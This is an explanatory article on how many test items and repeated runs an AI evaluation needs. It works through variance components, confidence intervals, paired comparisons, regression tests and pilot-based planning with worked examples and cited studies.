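# How many test items an AI evaluation needs when task families differ in variability

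## Items, runs and the sources of variation in a score

An AI evaluation tests how an AI model behaves. An evaluator gives the model a set of questions or tasks, scores the answers, and reports a figure such as the share it got right. The set is limited, but the evaluator usually wants to know about behaviour well beyond it. For example, someone might use two hundred requests to estimate how well a model will keep to a word limit on the requests users send next month. Another two hundred would have given a somewhat different estimate. How many questions or tasks an evaluator needs depends on how much the estimate tends to vary from one set to another, which differs between kinds of task.

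An *item* is one test question, prompt or task. A *run* is one attempt by the model at one item. The distinction matters because language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a model may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. A *task family* is a group of items meant to test the same kind of behaviour. Terms vary across the literature. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) uses "instance" for an item and "sample" for a run.

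When every run either passes or fails, each item has a success probability, the share of runs that would pass if the model attempted the item over and over. The *pass rate* of a family is the average of these probabilities across the items the family could contain. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, a model succeeds with probability 0.2 on three quarters of the items in a family and with probability 0.8 on the rest. The family's pass rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 35%, although no item has a success probability of 35%.

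### A formatting task and an open-ended judgement task

A *formatting task* sets a requirement for the form of the output, which a program can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a test of this kind with 541 prompts. One prompt is "Who built the first artificial ice rink?", with instructions to include a name, a location and a year and to use fewer than 487 words. The program counts the words, and the score doesn't depend on whether the answer names the right man.

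Someone still has to decide what the program accepts. If a prompt asks for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, a strict character comparison fails it. Zhou and colleagues added a loose check, which strips out font markers, the first line or the last line and passes the answer if any of these versions complies. Both checks give the same text the same result every time, but the loose one raised the pass rate of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, from 76.9% to 79.3%. It can also pass answers that broke the instruction.

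An *open-ended judgement task* has many acceptable answers, and a person or a model, the *judge*, has to assess their quality. For example, a user asks a model whether to go to the hospital. No program can grade the reply by counting, so evaluators often write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses this question as an example in its instructions for a judge model, with the rubric item that the reply tells the user to go. The judge sees the conversation and one rubric item, writes an explanation, and marks the item as met or not met.

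Rubric marks add up to a score, which a threshold can turn into a pass or a fail. *FrontierScience* (2026), a test of expert-level science, grades each of its research questions on a ten-point rubric and counts a score of seven or more as a success. Rubric-graded tasks can therefore produce ones and zeros, just as tasks marked right or wrong do, and the same arithmetic applies to both.

### From a pass rate to a standard error

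The *variance* of a set of results is the average squared distance from their mean, and the *standard deviation* is its square root. For pass/fail results both follow from the pass rate. Write a pass as 1, a fail as 0 and the pass rate as p. A share p of the results lies at a distance of 1 − p from the mean, and a share 1 − p lies at a distance of p. The average squared distance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

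This is largest at a pass rate of 50%, where it equals 0.25, and shrinks towards zero as the rate nears 0% or 100%.

The standard deviation describes how much single results vary. An evaluator also needs the *standard error*, which measures how far the average of n results is likely to lie from the true pass rate. For independent results, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of n. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, illustrates the difference with blood sugar. Among 36 people the standard deviation is 30 mg/dL, so the standard error of their average is 30/√36, or 5 mg/dL. Measuring more people would leave the standard deviation near 30 but shrink the standard error. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people or, in an evaluation, four times as many items.

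A *95% confidence interval* runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If a model passes 60 of 100 independent items, the standard error is √(0.24/100), or 4.9 percentage points, and the interval is roughly 50% to 70%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) write in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if such intervals are computed repeatedly in valid applications, 95% of them on average will contain the true value. The 95% is therefore not the probability that this particular interval contains the model's true pass rate.

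### Three sources of variation

An evaluation result could have been different if the evaluator had drawn other items, the model had behaved differently on that run, or the judge had scored the same answer differently.

*Between-item variance* measures how much the true success probability differs from item to item within a family. If some prompts are easy for the model and others hopeless, the score depends heavily on which ones are in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this precise by treating the items as a random draw from a large, unseen population of possible items, so that the evaluation estimates performance on that population. *Run-to-run variance* measures how much results differ when the model attempts the same item again. For an item with success probability q, it is q(1 − q), and the family's run-to-run variance is the average over its items. Scoring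 adds more variation when the judge is inconsistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 44.7% of the variance in two judge models' scores came from repeated scoring of the same answers.

Leave scoring error aside for the moment, and suppose the evaluator draws n items independently and runs each one R times. An item's average over its R runs strays from the family's pass rate for two reasons. The item is easier or harder than most, which contributes the full between-item variance however often the model attempts it. Luck on the individual runs contributes the run-to-run variance divided by R, since the luck partly averages out. Averaging over n independent items then divides the whole sum by n:

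**variance of the family average = (between-item variance + run-to-run variance / R) / n**

Adding items shrinks both the between-item and run-to-run terms, while adding runs per item shrinks only the run-to-run term. If the evaluator cares only about these n items, the between-item term drops out, and enough runs will make the estimate as precise as needed. The between-item term remains if the estimate is about new items. Dividing by n also assumes that the items are independent draws, which is false when some are close variants of one another.

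Milletarì and Kundu simulated what happens when an analyst overlooks this structure. They gave 20 tasks success probabilities drawn evenly from between 0 and 1 and generated 20 runs of each, for 400 results with an average of 48%. Treating the results as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while grouping the runs by task gave 7.3, almost three times as much. With 100 runs per task, the ungrouped standard error kept falling, but the grouped one stayed high because the data still covered only 20 tasks. An analyst can avoid this mistake by averaging the runs of each item first, then computing the standard error from those n item averages.

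### Two families with a 60% pass rate

The formula implies that two families with the same pass rate can have different sources of variance, which is easy to miss when each item gets a single run. For example, two families might both have a pass rate of 60%. In the even family, every item passes with probability 0.6, so the items do not differ and all the variance comes from the runs. In the split family, the model always passes 60% of the items and always fails the rest, so repeating an item never changes its result and all the variance comes from differences between items.

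| Family | Between-item variance | Run-to-run variance | Standard error, 100 items, 1 run each | Standard error, 100 items, 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even: every item passes with probability 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 4.9 points | 1.5 points |
| Split: 60% of items always pass, the rest never do | 0.24 | 0 | 4.9 points | 4.9 points |

With one run per item, the families have the same standard error and need the same number of items to estimate the pass rate on new items. This holds for any mixture of between-item and run-to-run variation, because each result is one with probability p and zero otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). In the earlier population with a 35% pass rate, the between-item variance is 0.0675 and the run-to-run variance is 0.16. They sum to 0.2275, which is 0.35 × 0.65.

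Running each item ten times cuts the standard error of the even family to 1.5 points, as much as a thousand fresh items would, but does not reduce the standard error of the split family. In the even family, a thousand runs of a single item would work equally well. A model that never varies its answers can still get a misleading score, as an example in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows. One model answers 50 of 100 true/false questions correctly and another answers 52. The draw of questions alone gives the count a standard deviation of about 5, so a lead of two is weak evidence of a real difference, even if both models would repeat every answer exactly.

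An evaluator who runs each item once cannot tell which family they are testing, because both produce about 60 passes and 40 fails. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs in its tests with model judges because a single-run design cannot separate run-to-run noise from the rest of the variation.

Sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, can also change the split without changing the pass rate. Miller imagines a true/false test on which success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a between-item variance of 1/12 and a run-to-run variance of 1/6. If the temperature is set to zero, the model always gives the answer it favoured, so half the items always pass and half always fail. The run-to-run variance falls to zero and the between-item variance rises to 1/4, leaving the total unchanged. An evaluator who lowered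 the temperature to get a steadier score would have turned variation that repeated runs can reduce into variation that they cannot. Wang found a similar shift when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the variance came from differences between questions at a temperature of 0.2 and from differences between runs at 0.8, while the total was about the same.

Tasks of the same broad kind can also differ in how their variance divides between items and runs. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) estimated the variance components for five models on two sets of open-ended conversations scored by judges. On MT-Bench, which has 80 general questions in eight categories, between-item variance exceeded run-to-run variance for every model. On MindEval, which has 50 simulated mental-health support sessions, between-item variance was 27 to 79 times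 smaller than on MT-Bench, and for four of the five models it fell below run-to-run variance. MindEval's narrower scoring scale accounts for only about a factor of five. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the test's design, which applies the same rubrics to different user profiles, so the sessions are about equally hard. Repeated runs are therefore far more useful, relative to new items, on MindEval than on MT-Bench.

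### A formatting family at 95% and a judgement family at 60%

A running example makes the later calculations concrete. An evaluator has two task families. The model passes 95% of the time on the formatting family and 60% of the time on the judgement family. With one run per item, the figures are:

| Family | Pass rate | Variance of one result | Standard deviation | Standard error with 100 independent items |
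|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 95% | 0.0475 | 0.218 | 2.2 points |
| Judgement | 60% | 0.24 | 0.490 | 4.9 points |

Both pass rates are assumptions chosen for illustration. A single judgement result has about five times the variance of a single formatting result, entirely because the assumed pass rates are 60% and 95%. When Zhou and colleagues ran IFEval in 2023, Google's PaLM 2 S passed 43.1% of the prompts under the strict rule, so the variance of one result was 0.245, slightly above that of the judgement family here. If an evaluator had budgeted few items for that model because a program could check its answers, the estimate would have been slightly less precise than one from the same number of judgement items at a 60% pass rate.

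## Stating the question and computing a first sample size

A score of 60% on 200 judgement items can estimate either how often the model passes those 200 items or how often it would pass items of the same kind, including items not in the test. The standard error differs between the two, so an evaluator has to choose one before computing a sample size.

### A fixed set of items or a wider population

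Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call the first quantity *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy* in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published their report in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

The standard error depends on whether the evaluation estimates generalized or benchmark accuracy. The earlier family has a 35% pass rate, a between-item variance of 0.0675 and a run-to-run variance of 0.16. With 100 items and one run of each, its standard error is 4.8 points for generalized accuracy and 4.0 points for benchmark accuracy, because the between-item term drops out for benchmark accuracy. With ten runs of each item, the standard errors are 2.9 and 1.3 points.

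Keller and colleagues compared ways of computing such uncertainties for 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, shows wider intervals for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a buyer could be confident that one model did better on this test without knowing which would do better on similar questions.

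The usual standard error gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy, but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues got narrower intervals for generalized accuracy from a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. These narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which an evaluator can check.

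The same method separates variation between questions from variation between attempts. Some of the models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one that asks whether an argument is valid. The table questions differed more from one another, while the models' answers to the same question varied more between attempts on the argument task. Restricting the claim to a fixed set of questions would therefore narrow the interval more for the table task.

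A fixed set of items is the right target when only those items matter. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are public. A company that needs a model to fill in forty particular contract templates is in the same position. Because the items are given, the company only has to decide how many times to run each one.

Most evaluators want to know about the population. The sample-size formulas assume this, and also that the items are random draws from that population. If staff wrote items that differ from what users ask for, adding more of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't make it represent users' requests.

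### Estimating, comparing and checking for a regression

The sample size also depends on what the evaluator will do with the score. Someone who reports a pass rate wants a narrow interval around it. Someone choosing between two models cares more about which has the higher rate than about the rates themselves. Someone who has compressed a model or rewritten its instructions wants to know whether the model now performs worse, which engineers call a *regression*.

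A test can be large enough for one of these purposes and too small for another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight suites of safety prompts and calculates how often each would detect the difference between a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time and one that gives them 0.5% of the time. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, would detect it 18.7% of the time, and none of the eight would reach 80%. Several are still large enough to put a useful upper limit on a single model's harm rate.

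### The number of items for a rate

Call the distance from the estimate to either end of its 95% interval the half-width, h. With one run per item,

h = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

**n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h²**

For an interval of plus or minus 3 points, h is 0.03, and 1.96²/h² is about 4,268. Multiplying this by a family's variance and rounding up gives the number of items it needs. The formatting family has a variance of 0.0475 and needs 203 items. The judgement family has a variance of 0.24 and needs 1,025.

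The fivefold gap depends on using the same margin of plus or minus 3 points for both families. An interval of 92% to 98% for the formatting family covers failure rates from 2% to 8%, which may be too wide for someone who has to handle the failures. Narrowing it to plus or minus 1 point takes 1,825 formatting items, more than the judgement family needs for plus or minus 3. The formula also relies on a normal approximation, which becomes inaccurate when the expected number of failures is small, and the 203 formatting items would produce only about ten.

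### What happens when the assumed pass rate is wrong

The formula needs a pass rate, which the evaluator doesn't yet know and has to guess. An error in the guess affects the sample size most near 0% or 100%, where the variance changes quickly. If the true formatting rate is 90%, the variance is 0.09 instead of 0.0475, and the evaluator needs 385 items instead of 203. PaLM 2 S scored 43.1% on IFEval, so 203 prompts would have given an interval of plus or minus 6.8 points, over twice the planned width.

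A wrong guess about a family's true rate hardly changes the margin of error when both the guess and the true rate are near 50%. If the judgement family's true rate turns out to be 50%, for example, the 1,025 items give a margin of plus or minus 3.1 points.

The cautious choice is to assume p = 0.5, where the variance is largest. This gives 1,068 items for plus or minus 3 points, which is enough whatever the true rate is. It adds 43 items for the judgement family and 865 for the formatting family, which is a lot if the 95% guess was right. An evaluator who knows something about the likely rate can use fewer items by planning for the plausible rate closest to 50%. For example, if earlier versions of a model never fell below 85% on similar tasks, planning for 85% gives 545 items.

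### The number of items for a difference

An evaluator comparing two models may report a difference when the models are equally good, or miss a difference that exists. Evaluators usually limit the chance of the first error to 5% and set the *power*, the probability of detecting a true difference of a stated size, at 80%.

Let V be the variance of the difference between the two models' results on one item each, so that the average difference over n items has a standard error S = √(V/n). The evaluator announces a difference if the observed gap is larger than 1.96 S, which happens about 5% of the time when the models are equally good. Now suppose the true difference is d. The observed gaps scatter around d, and 80% of them lie above d − 0.84 S. For that 80% to clear the threshold, d − 0.84 S must equal 1.96 S, so d must be 2.80 S. Squaring this and putting V/n in place of S² gives

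**n = 7.85 × V / d²**

If each model gets a separate set of items, the two results are independent and their variances add. Suppose the first model passes 95% of formatting items and the second passes 92%. Then V is 0.0475 + 0.0736, or 0.1211, and detecting the 3-point difference takes about 1,060 items per model. With pass rates of 60% and 63% on judgement items, V is 0.24 + 0.2331, or 0.4731, and each model needs about 4,130 items. For harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same formula gives about 4,670 prompts per model, which is the figure in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

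Detecting a 3-point difference between the judgement rates therefore takes four times as many items per model as estimating one of them to within 3 points. The second model's variance accounts for a factor of about two, and the power requirement accounts for the other factor of two. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would fall short of the threshold half the time, so the evaluator needs a smaller standard error to detect the difference 80% of the time.

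### Running both models on the same items

Wang likens testing models on separate item sets to comparing exam results from different years. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both take the same exam, a difference in the questions can't explain the gap, so the same gap is stronger evidence that one student is better. A *paired comparison* applies this to models by running both on every item and analysing the difference in their scores on each one.

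With one run per item, the difference on each item is 1 if only the first model passes, −1 if only the second passes, and 0 if they get the same result. The square of the difference is 1 whenever the models disagree. The average square is therefore the disagreement rate, the share of items on which exactly one model passes. Subtracting the square of the average difference gives the variance:

V = disagreement rate − d².

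If the models disagree on 6% of formatting items and 20% of judgement items, V for a 3-point difference is 0.0591 for formatting and 0.1991 for judgement. The formula then gives about 515 formatting items and 1,740 judgement items.

| Purpose and design | Formatting items | Judgement items |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate one pass rate to within 3 points | 203 | 1,025 |
| Detect a 3-point difference, separate items (per model) | about 1,060 | about 4,130 |
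| Detect a 3-point difference, same items | about 515 | about 1,740 |

If items are expensive to write, the saving is larger than the table shows, because two separate formatting sets contain about 2,120 items in total, while the paired design uses the same 515 items twice.

### When pairing helps little

Pairing works because items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. If a sample contains unusually many hard items, both scores fall and the difference between them changes little. Miller shows that pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference by twice the covariance between the models' success probabilities, divided by the number of items. The reduction is large when the same items are easy or hard for both models, and zero when an item's difficulty for one model is unrelated to its difficulty for the other.

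Pairing does not reduce the variance due to chance in individual runs. In the earlier family, where every item passes with probability 0.6, there is no variation in item difficulty for pairing to cancel out. Two runs of the same model would disagree on 48% of the items. Two models with pass rates of 60% and 63% on every item would disagree on 47.4%, and the paired formula would give the same 4,130 items as separate sets. Averaging repeated runs reduces the variance due to chance.

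The 6% and 20% disagreement rates are assumptions, but they can be checked against measurements from real models. Wang measured paired variances for over a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, on many evaluations, the variance of the difference is close to p(1 − p), the variance of one model's results. Pairing would then roughly halve the number of items needed compared with separate sets. For the formatting family, p(1 − p) is 0.0475 or 0.0736, depending on which model's pass rate is used, and the assumed variance of 0.0591 lies between them. For the judgement family, it is 0.24 at a pass rate of 60%, which would require about 2,090 items instead of 1,740.

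Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, fitted an equation that uses two models' accuracies to predict how often they agree. They based it on ten strong models tested on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. For the running example, the equation predicts disagreement of about 6% for the formatting family and 25% for the judgement family. The 25% figure is an extrapolation, because the ten models mostly had high accuracies, but it roughly agrees with Wang's rule. The 1,740 items are therefore probably somewhat too few for comparing two ordinary models. If the true disagreement rate were 30%, the power at that size would fall from 80% to about 63%.

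Evaluators often analyse paired pass/fail results with McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which the models disagree. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) applies the test to 19 models and explains that items on which both measurements agree carry no information about a difference between the measurements. The agreement rate still matters when planning the sample size, because a 515-item test with 6% disagreement has only about 31 items that the comparison can use.

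### Working backwards from a fixed number of items

When the number of items is already fixed, the formula can be turned round to give the *minimum detectable difference*, the smallest true difference that the test will detect with 80% probability:

d = 2.80 × √(V/n).

*DRBENCHER* (2026) is a benchmark of questions that require looking up facts and calculating with them. On its 268 questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1%, Google's Gemini Flash 18.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 10.6%. McNemar's test showed a clear difference between Claude and GPT-5.2 but no significant difference between Claude and Gemini. Wang's rule of thumb gives a minimum detectable difference of about 6.9 points for a test of this size and accuracy. The 9.5-point gap between Claude and GPT-5.2 exceeds that minimum. The 1.7-point gap between Claude and Gemini was too small for the test to detect reliably, so the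 non-significant result is not evidence that the two models are equally good.

An observed gap smaller than the minimum detectable difference can still be significant. The threshold for significance is 1.96 standard errors and the minimum detectable difference is 2.80, so an observed gap about 70% as large as the minimum detectable difference is enough. *Music I Care About* (2026), which tests how well models perceive music, reports a similar result. Its calculation gave 300 questions for a 6-point difference, but in practice observed gaps of 3.5 points or more were also significant. A designer who planned for 3.5 points would be too optimistic, because a true difference of that size would often produce a smaller observed gap.

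### Looking for a regression

A regression test compares a model with an altered version of itself. The two versions usually agree on most items, so a paired test can detect small changes if the evaluator knows or can bound how often they disagree. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (Zhuang, Li and Fan, 2026) works through the case of quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. The paper simplifies the formula by using the whole disagreement rate as V, which overstates the variance very slightly and makes the answer slightly conservative.

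Zhuang and colleagues compared four models before and after compression to 4 bits on four benchmarks, with 500 items each. If the two versions of a model disagree on 10% of items, 500 items can detect a change of 4.0 points. All sixteen observed changes were smaller. The largest was a 3.2-point drop on WinoGrande, which tests what pronouns refer to. That drop would be detectable if the versions disagreed on only 5% of items, since the limit would then be 2.8 points. Zhuang and colleagues could not calculate the actual disagreement rate because they had kept only the average scores. Saving the result of every item takes almost no extra effort and would have let them do so.

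They also found that switching between three prompt templates moved scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 2 to 10 points. The template trial used only 50 questions, so these figures are rough. But a change of wording could easily hide the effect of compression, so both versions should get exactly the same prompts.

An evaluator who only cares about a drop can use a one-sided test, which replaces 1.96 with 1.64 and reduces the number of items by about a fifth. There is good reason to use the saved items to increase power, because at 80% power the test misses one in five regressions of the stated size, which may be worse than an occasional false alarm. Raising the power to 90% takes about a third more items.

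Finding no significant drop does not show that the model is as good as before. To rule out a drop of 3 points, the whole confidence interval for the change in score has to lie above −3 points. If the true score is unchanged, the sample size for detecting a 3-point difference also gives about an 80% chance of ruling out a 3-point drop. The paired formatting test with 515 items would be large enough for either purpose.

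### From underpowered tests to planned ones

Zhuang and colleagues trace the calculation for paired pass/fail results to a 1968 paper by Miettinen. But *NLPStatTest* (2020), which introduced a toolkit for comparing systems, noted that power analysis was still rare in natural language processing, though standard in psychology and clinical trials.

Card and colleagues collected 57 claims of a new best result on GLUE from 14 papers and estimated the smallest difference each test set could detect. For MRPC, a paraphrase test with 1,725 items, this was about 1.6 points, while the average claimed improvement was 0.6. They estimated that only 46% of the claims came from comparisons with adequate power. They predicted this figure from typical agreement rates because most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set.

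Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. In one of their examples, a new model is 2 points better than the old one and the two agree on 90% of items. With 500 items, the test detects the improvement only about a quarter of the time. When it does, the observed gap is on average 1.9 times the true one, because only an unusually favorable sample of items makes the gap large enough to be significant. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 80% and the exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.1. The formula gives about 1,950 items for this case, which agrees well with their simulation.

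Experiments on open-ended tasks also tended to have too few items. Among papers from a 2019 conference that used human ratings, 69% of the experiments had 100 items or fewer. Card and colleagues simulated the most common design, 100 items with three raters each. With the variation typical of their data, this design lacked the power to detect differences between models smaller than a fifth of the rating scale.

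Miller brought this kind of planning to language model evaluations in 2024, with a formula that covers paired comparisons and repeated runs. In the worked example, two models' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Run-to-run variance is zero because the scores are the probabilities themselves. Miller puts the variance of the difference at 1/9, calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000.

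The assumptions behind that advice actually give a variance of 1/12, because the two models contribute 1/12 each and their correlation removes 1/12. About 727 questions would then be enough. But ordinary pass/fail results add a run-to-run variance of 1/6 for each model, so with one run per question the same comparison would need about 3,630 questions.

Later work has applied the method more widely. *Ask Which, Not How Good* cites a 2026 analysis by The Machine Learning Society that used Miller's approach and found that many published gaps between models were no larger than their noise. Basile, Sarvazyan and González (2026) released sk-power, a free Python library that simulates an evaluation and estimates the smallest difference it could detect, in *How Many Samples Do We Need?* Simulation is useful when a score is too complicated for a simple formula, but the user has to supply realistic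 assumptions.

Such planning is not yet routine. NIST's draft guidance *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released for comment in early 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises readers to estimate the required sample size from a pilot and add a margin, because the pilot's variance estimate is uncertain.

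## Measuring variability with a pilot and choosing between new items and repeated runs

The sample sizes so far depend on guessed pass rates and disagreement rates, and they assume one run per item. An evaluator can instead estimate these rates from a *pilot*, a small first round of testing. If each item in the pilot is run more than once, the evaluator can also separate between-item variance from run-to-run variance, and so decide whether to spend the rest of the budget on new items or on repeated runs.

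### Running the pilot

The evaluator draws items at random from each family and runs each one two or three times, with the prompts, temperature and scoring planned for the main evaluation. The runs must be separate attempts, because if a provider stores the first answer and returns it again, the run-to-run variance will look like zero.

Suppose each of n items gets R runs, and call the share of an item's runs that pass its average, a. The calculation for one family then has four steps:

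1. For each item, compute a(1 − a) × R/(R − 1). The factor R/(R − 1) is there because a few runs vary less around their own average than around the item's true success probability.
2. Average these figures over the items. The result estimates the run-to-run variance, W.
3. Compute the variance of the item averages, dividing by n − 1, and subtract W/R. The remainder estimates the between-item variance, B.
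4. Divide B by B + W to get the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the total variance that is due to differences between items.

With two runs per item, step 1 gives 0.5 when the runs disagree and 0 when they agree, so W is half the share of items whose runs disagree.

For example, an evaluator runs 20 judgement items twice each. Ten pass both times, six fail both times, and four pass once. The overall pass rate is 60%. The runs disagree on 20% of items, so W is 0.10. The item averages are 1, 0 and 0.5, and their squared distances from 0.6 add up to 3.8. Dividing by 19 gives 0.20, and subtracting W/2, or 0.05, leaves a B of 0.15. The intraclass correlation is 0.15/0.25, or 0.60. (The two variances sum to 0.25 instead of 0.24 because step 3 divides by 19 and not 20.)

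An intraclass correlation of 0 means that all items have the same success probability, as in the even family described earlier. The correlation is 1 in the split family, where every item always passes or always fails. If a judge scores each run once, W also includes any inconsistency in the judge's scoring.

### Why the subtraction matters

The subtraction in step 3 removes the variation in item averages caused by luck on individual runs. Without it, the example would give a between-item variance of 0.20 and an intraclass correlation of 0.67. Testing more items would not correct these overestimates, because their size depends on the number of runs per item.

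Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, used a formula without the subtraction. They ran AI agents up to 64 times per question on GAIA, a test that requires reasoning, web search and other tools. For OpenAI's GPT-4o on the hardest level, the estimated intraclass correlation was 0.43 with two runs, 0.38 with four, 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. They concluded that the estimate needs 8 to 16 runs to stabilize on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest. But omitting the subtraction would by itself raise the estimate from a true value of 0.30 to about 0.40 with four runs and 0.35 with eight, which explains most of the change they saw. An evaluator who does subtract can start with two or three runs per question.

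The same paper gives a simple standard-error formula that divides by the total number of runs, as if every run were a new question. For GPT-4o on the 53 easiest GAIA questions, that formula gives a margin of error of 1.4 points. The paper's results table lists 8.7 points, which matches a calculation from the question averages. An evaluator who used the formula to support a claim about new questions would report an interval about six times too narrow.

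Another common shortcut is to run the whole test several times and measure how much the total score varies. Wang compares this with the item-by-item calculation on a simulated test of 100 items with five runs each. Both are right on average, but the shortcut's estimate has about 500 times the variance, because five total scores contain much less information than 500 separate results.

### More items or more runs

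Suppose the evaluator can afford a fixed number of runs, T, and new items cost nothing. With n items and R runs of each, T = nR, and the variance of the family average is

B/n + W/(nR) = B/n + W/T.

The second term is the same however the evaluator divides the runs. The first shrinks as n grows, so the best design is one run on each of T items. With the pilot's estimates and 400 runs, the standard errors are:

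| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 400 items, 1 run each | 2.5 points |
| 200 items, 2 runs each | 3.2 points |
| 80 items, 5 runs each | 4.6 points |
| 40 items, 10 runs each | 6.3 points |

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used a 30-item pilot to plan an evaluation on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. About 80% of the variance came from differences between questions, so the plan was to use calls on new questions first and vary the prompt wording only after the remaining 170 questions ran out. Repeating every call three times instead gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large, depending on the call budget.

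New items are also preferable to repeated runs when the target is a fixed benchmark too large to run in full. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the variance for a random subset of such a benchmark. Sampling M of its N items multiplies the between-item term by 1 − M/N. Sampling 250 of 500 items therefore halves the term, and using all 500 removes it, after which only repeated runs can reduce the error.

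### The limit on what repetition can gain

Unlimited runs of the same items would reduce the variance from B + W to B, which would narrow the interval to √(intraclass correlation) times its single-run width. In the example, that factor is √0.60, or 0.77, so repeated runs can narrow the interval by at most 23%. Five runs per item already narrow it by 18%.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the maintainers of inspect_evals, an open-source collection of AI evaluations, use a pilot to decide how many times to repeat each item. They run 100 random items ten times each, then choose enough runs per item that W divided by the number of runs is much smaller than the variance of the item averages. Five runs would arguably satisfy this rule in the example, since they reduce the run-to-run contribution to 0.02, against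 a between-item variance of 0.15. The rule shows when further runs of the same items add little, but it doesn't compare those runs with new items, which may have been the better choice from the start.

### When items cost more than runs

New items are rarely free. Someone has to write a judgement item and its rubric, and often a second person checks them. Let c_p be the cost of an item and c_g the cost of one run, including scoring. An item with R runs costs c_p + R × c_g, so a budget C pays for C/(c_p + R × c_g) items. The variance of the average is then

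(B + W/R)(c_p + R × c_g)/C.

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and only two of them depend on R. One is B × c_g × R, which grows with R because money spent on runs can't buy items. The other is W × c_p/R, which falls as the runs average out. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

**R\* = √(W × c_p / (B × c_g))**

Suppose a judgement item costs $10 and a run with its scoring costs 50 cents. With W = 0.10 and B = 0.15, R\* is √(0.10 × 10 / (0.15 × 0.50)), or about 3.7. A budget of $5,000 then gives:

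| Runs per item | Items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 476 | 2.29 points |
| 2 | 454 | 2.10 points |
| 4 | 416 | 2.05 points |
| 10 | 333 | 2.19 points |

Four runs per item are best, but two are almost as good, and even ten are better than one. Formatting items are often much cheaper to write. If an item costs about as much as a run, the formula gives less than 1 unless W is larger than B, and the evaluator should run each item once. The formula gives every item in a family the same number of runs, although repeated runs help more on noisier items.

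Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) derive this rule in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* and apply it to coding problems. Their W is 0.28 times their B, and they calculate that repetition becomes worthwhile when a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, which is where R\* passes 1. Since an evaluator can't do a fraction of a run, a second run is worthwhile only when a problem costs more than about seven times as much as a run.

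A mistake in the cost ratio has little effect on the interval's width. In their data, five runs per problem is optimal when a problem costs as much as about 88 runs. If a problem actually costs ten times that, using five runs makes the interval 1.3% wider than the best choice would. If it costs a tenth of that, the interval is 9% wider.

### Intraclass correlations in real evaluations

The gain from repeated runs depends on the intraclass correlation, which differs widely between tests. Zhou, Wen and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, with two prompts and five runs per prompt. They used LeetCode's own test programs to check whether each solution passed. For the 14 models run under consistent settings, the median intraclass correlation with the more detailed prompt was 0.744, with a range from 0.59 to 0.95. More runs would narrow the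 confidence interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the model with the lowest correlation.

This is because most problems were either easy for a given model or beyond its ability. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its runs, nearly the same rate as the judgement family in the running example, but its intraclass correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.60 for that family.

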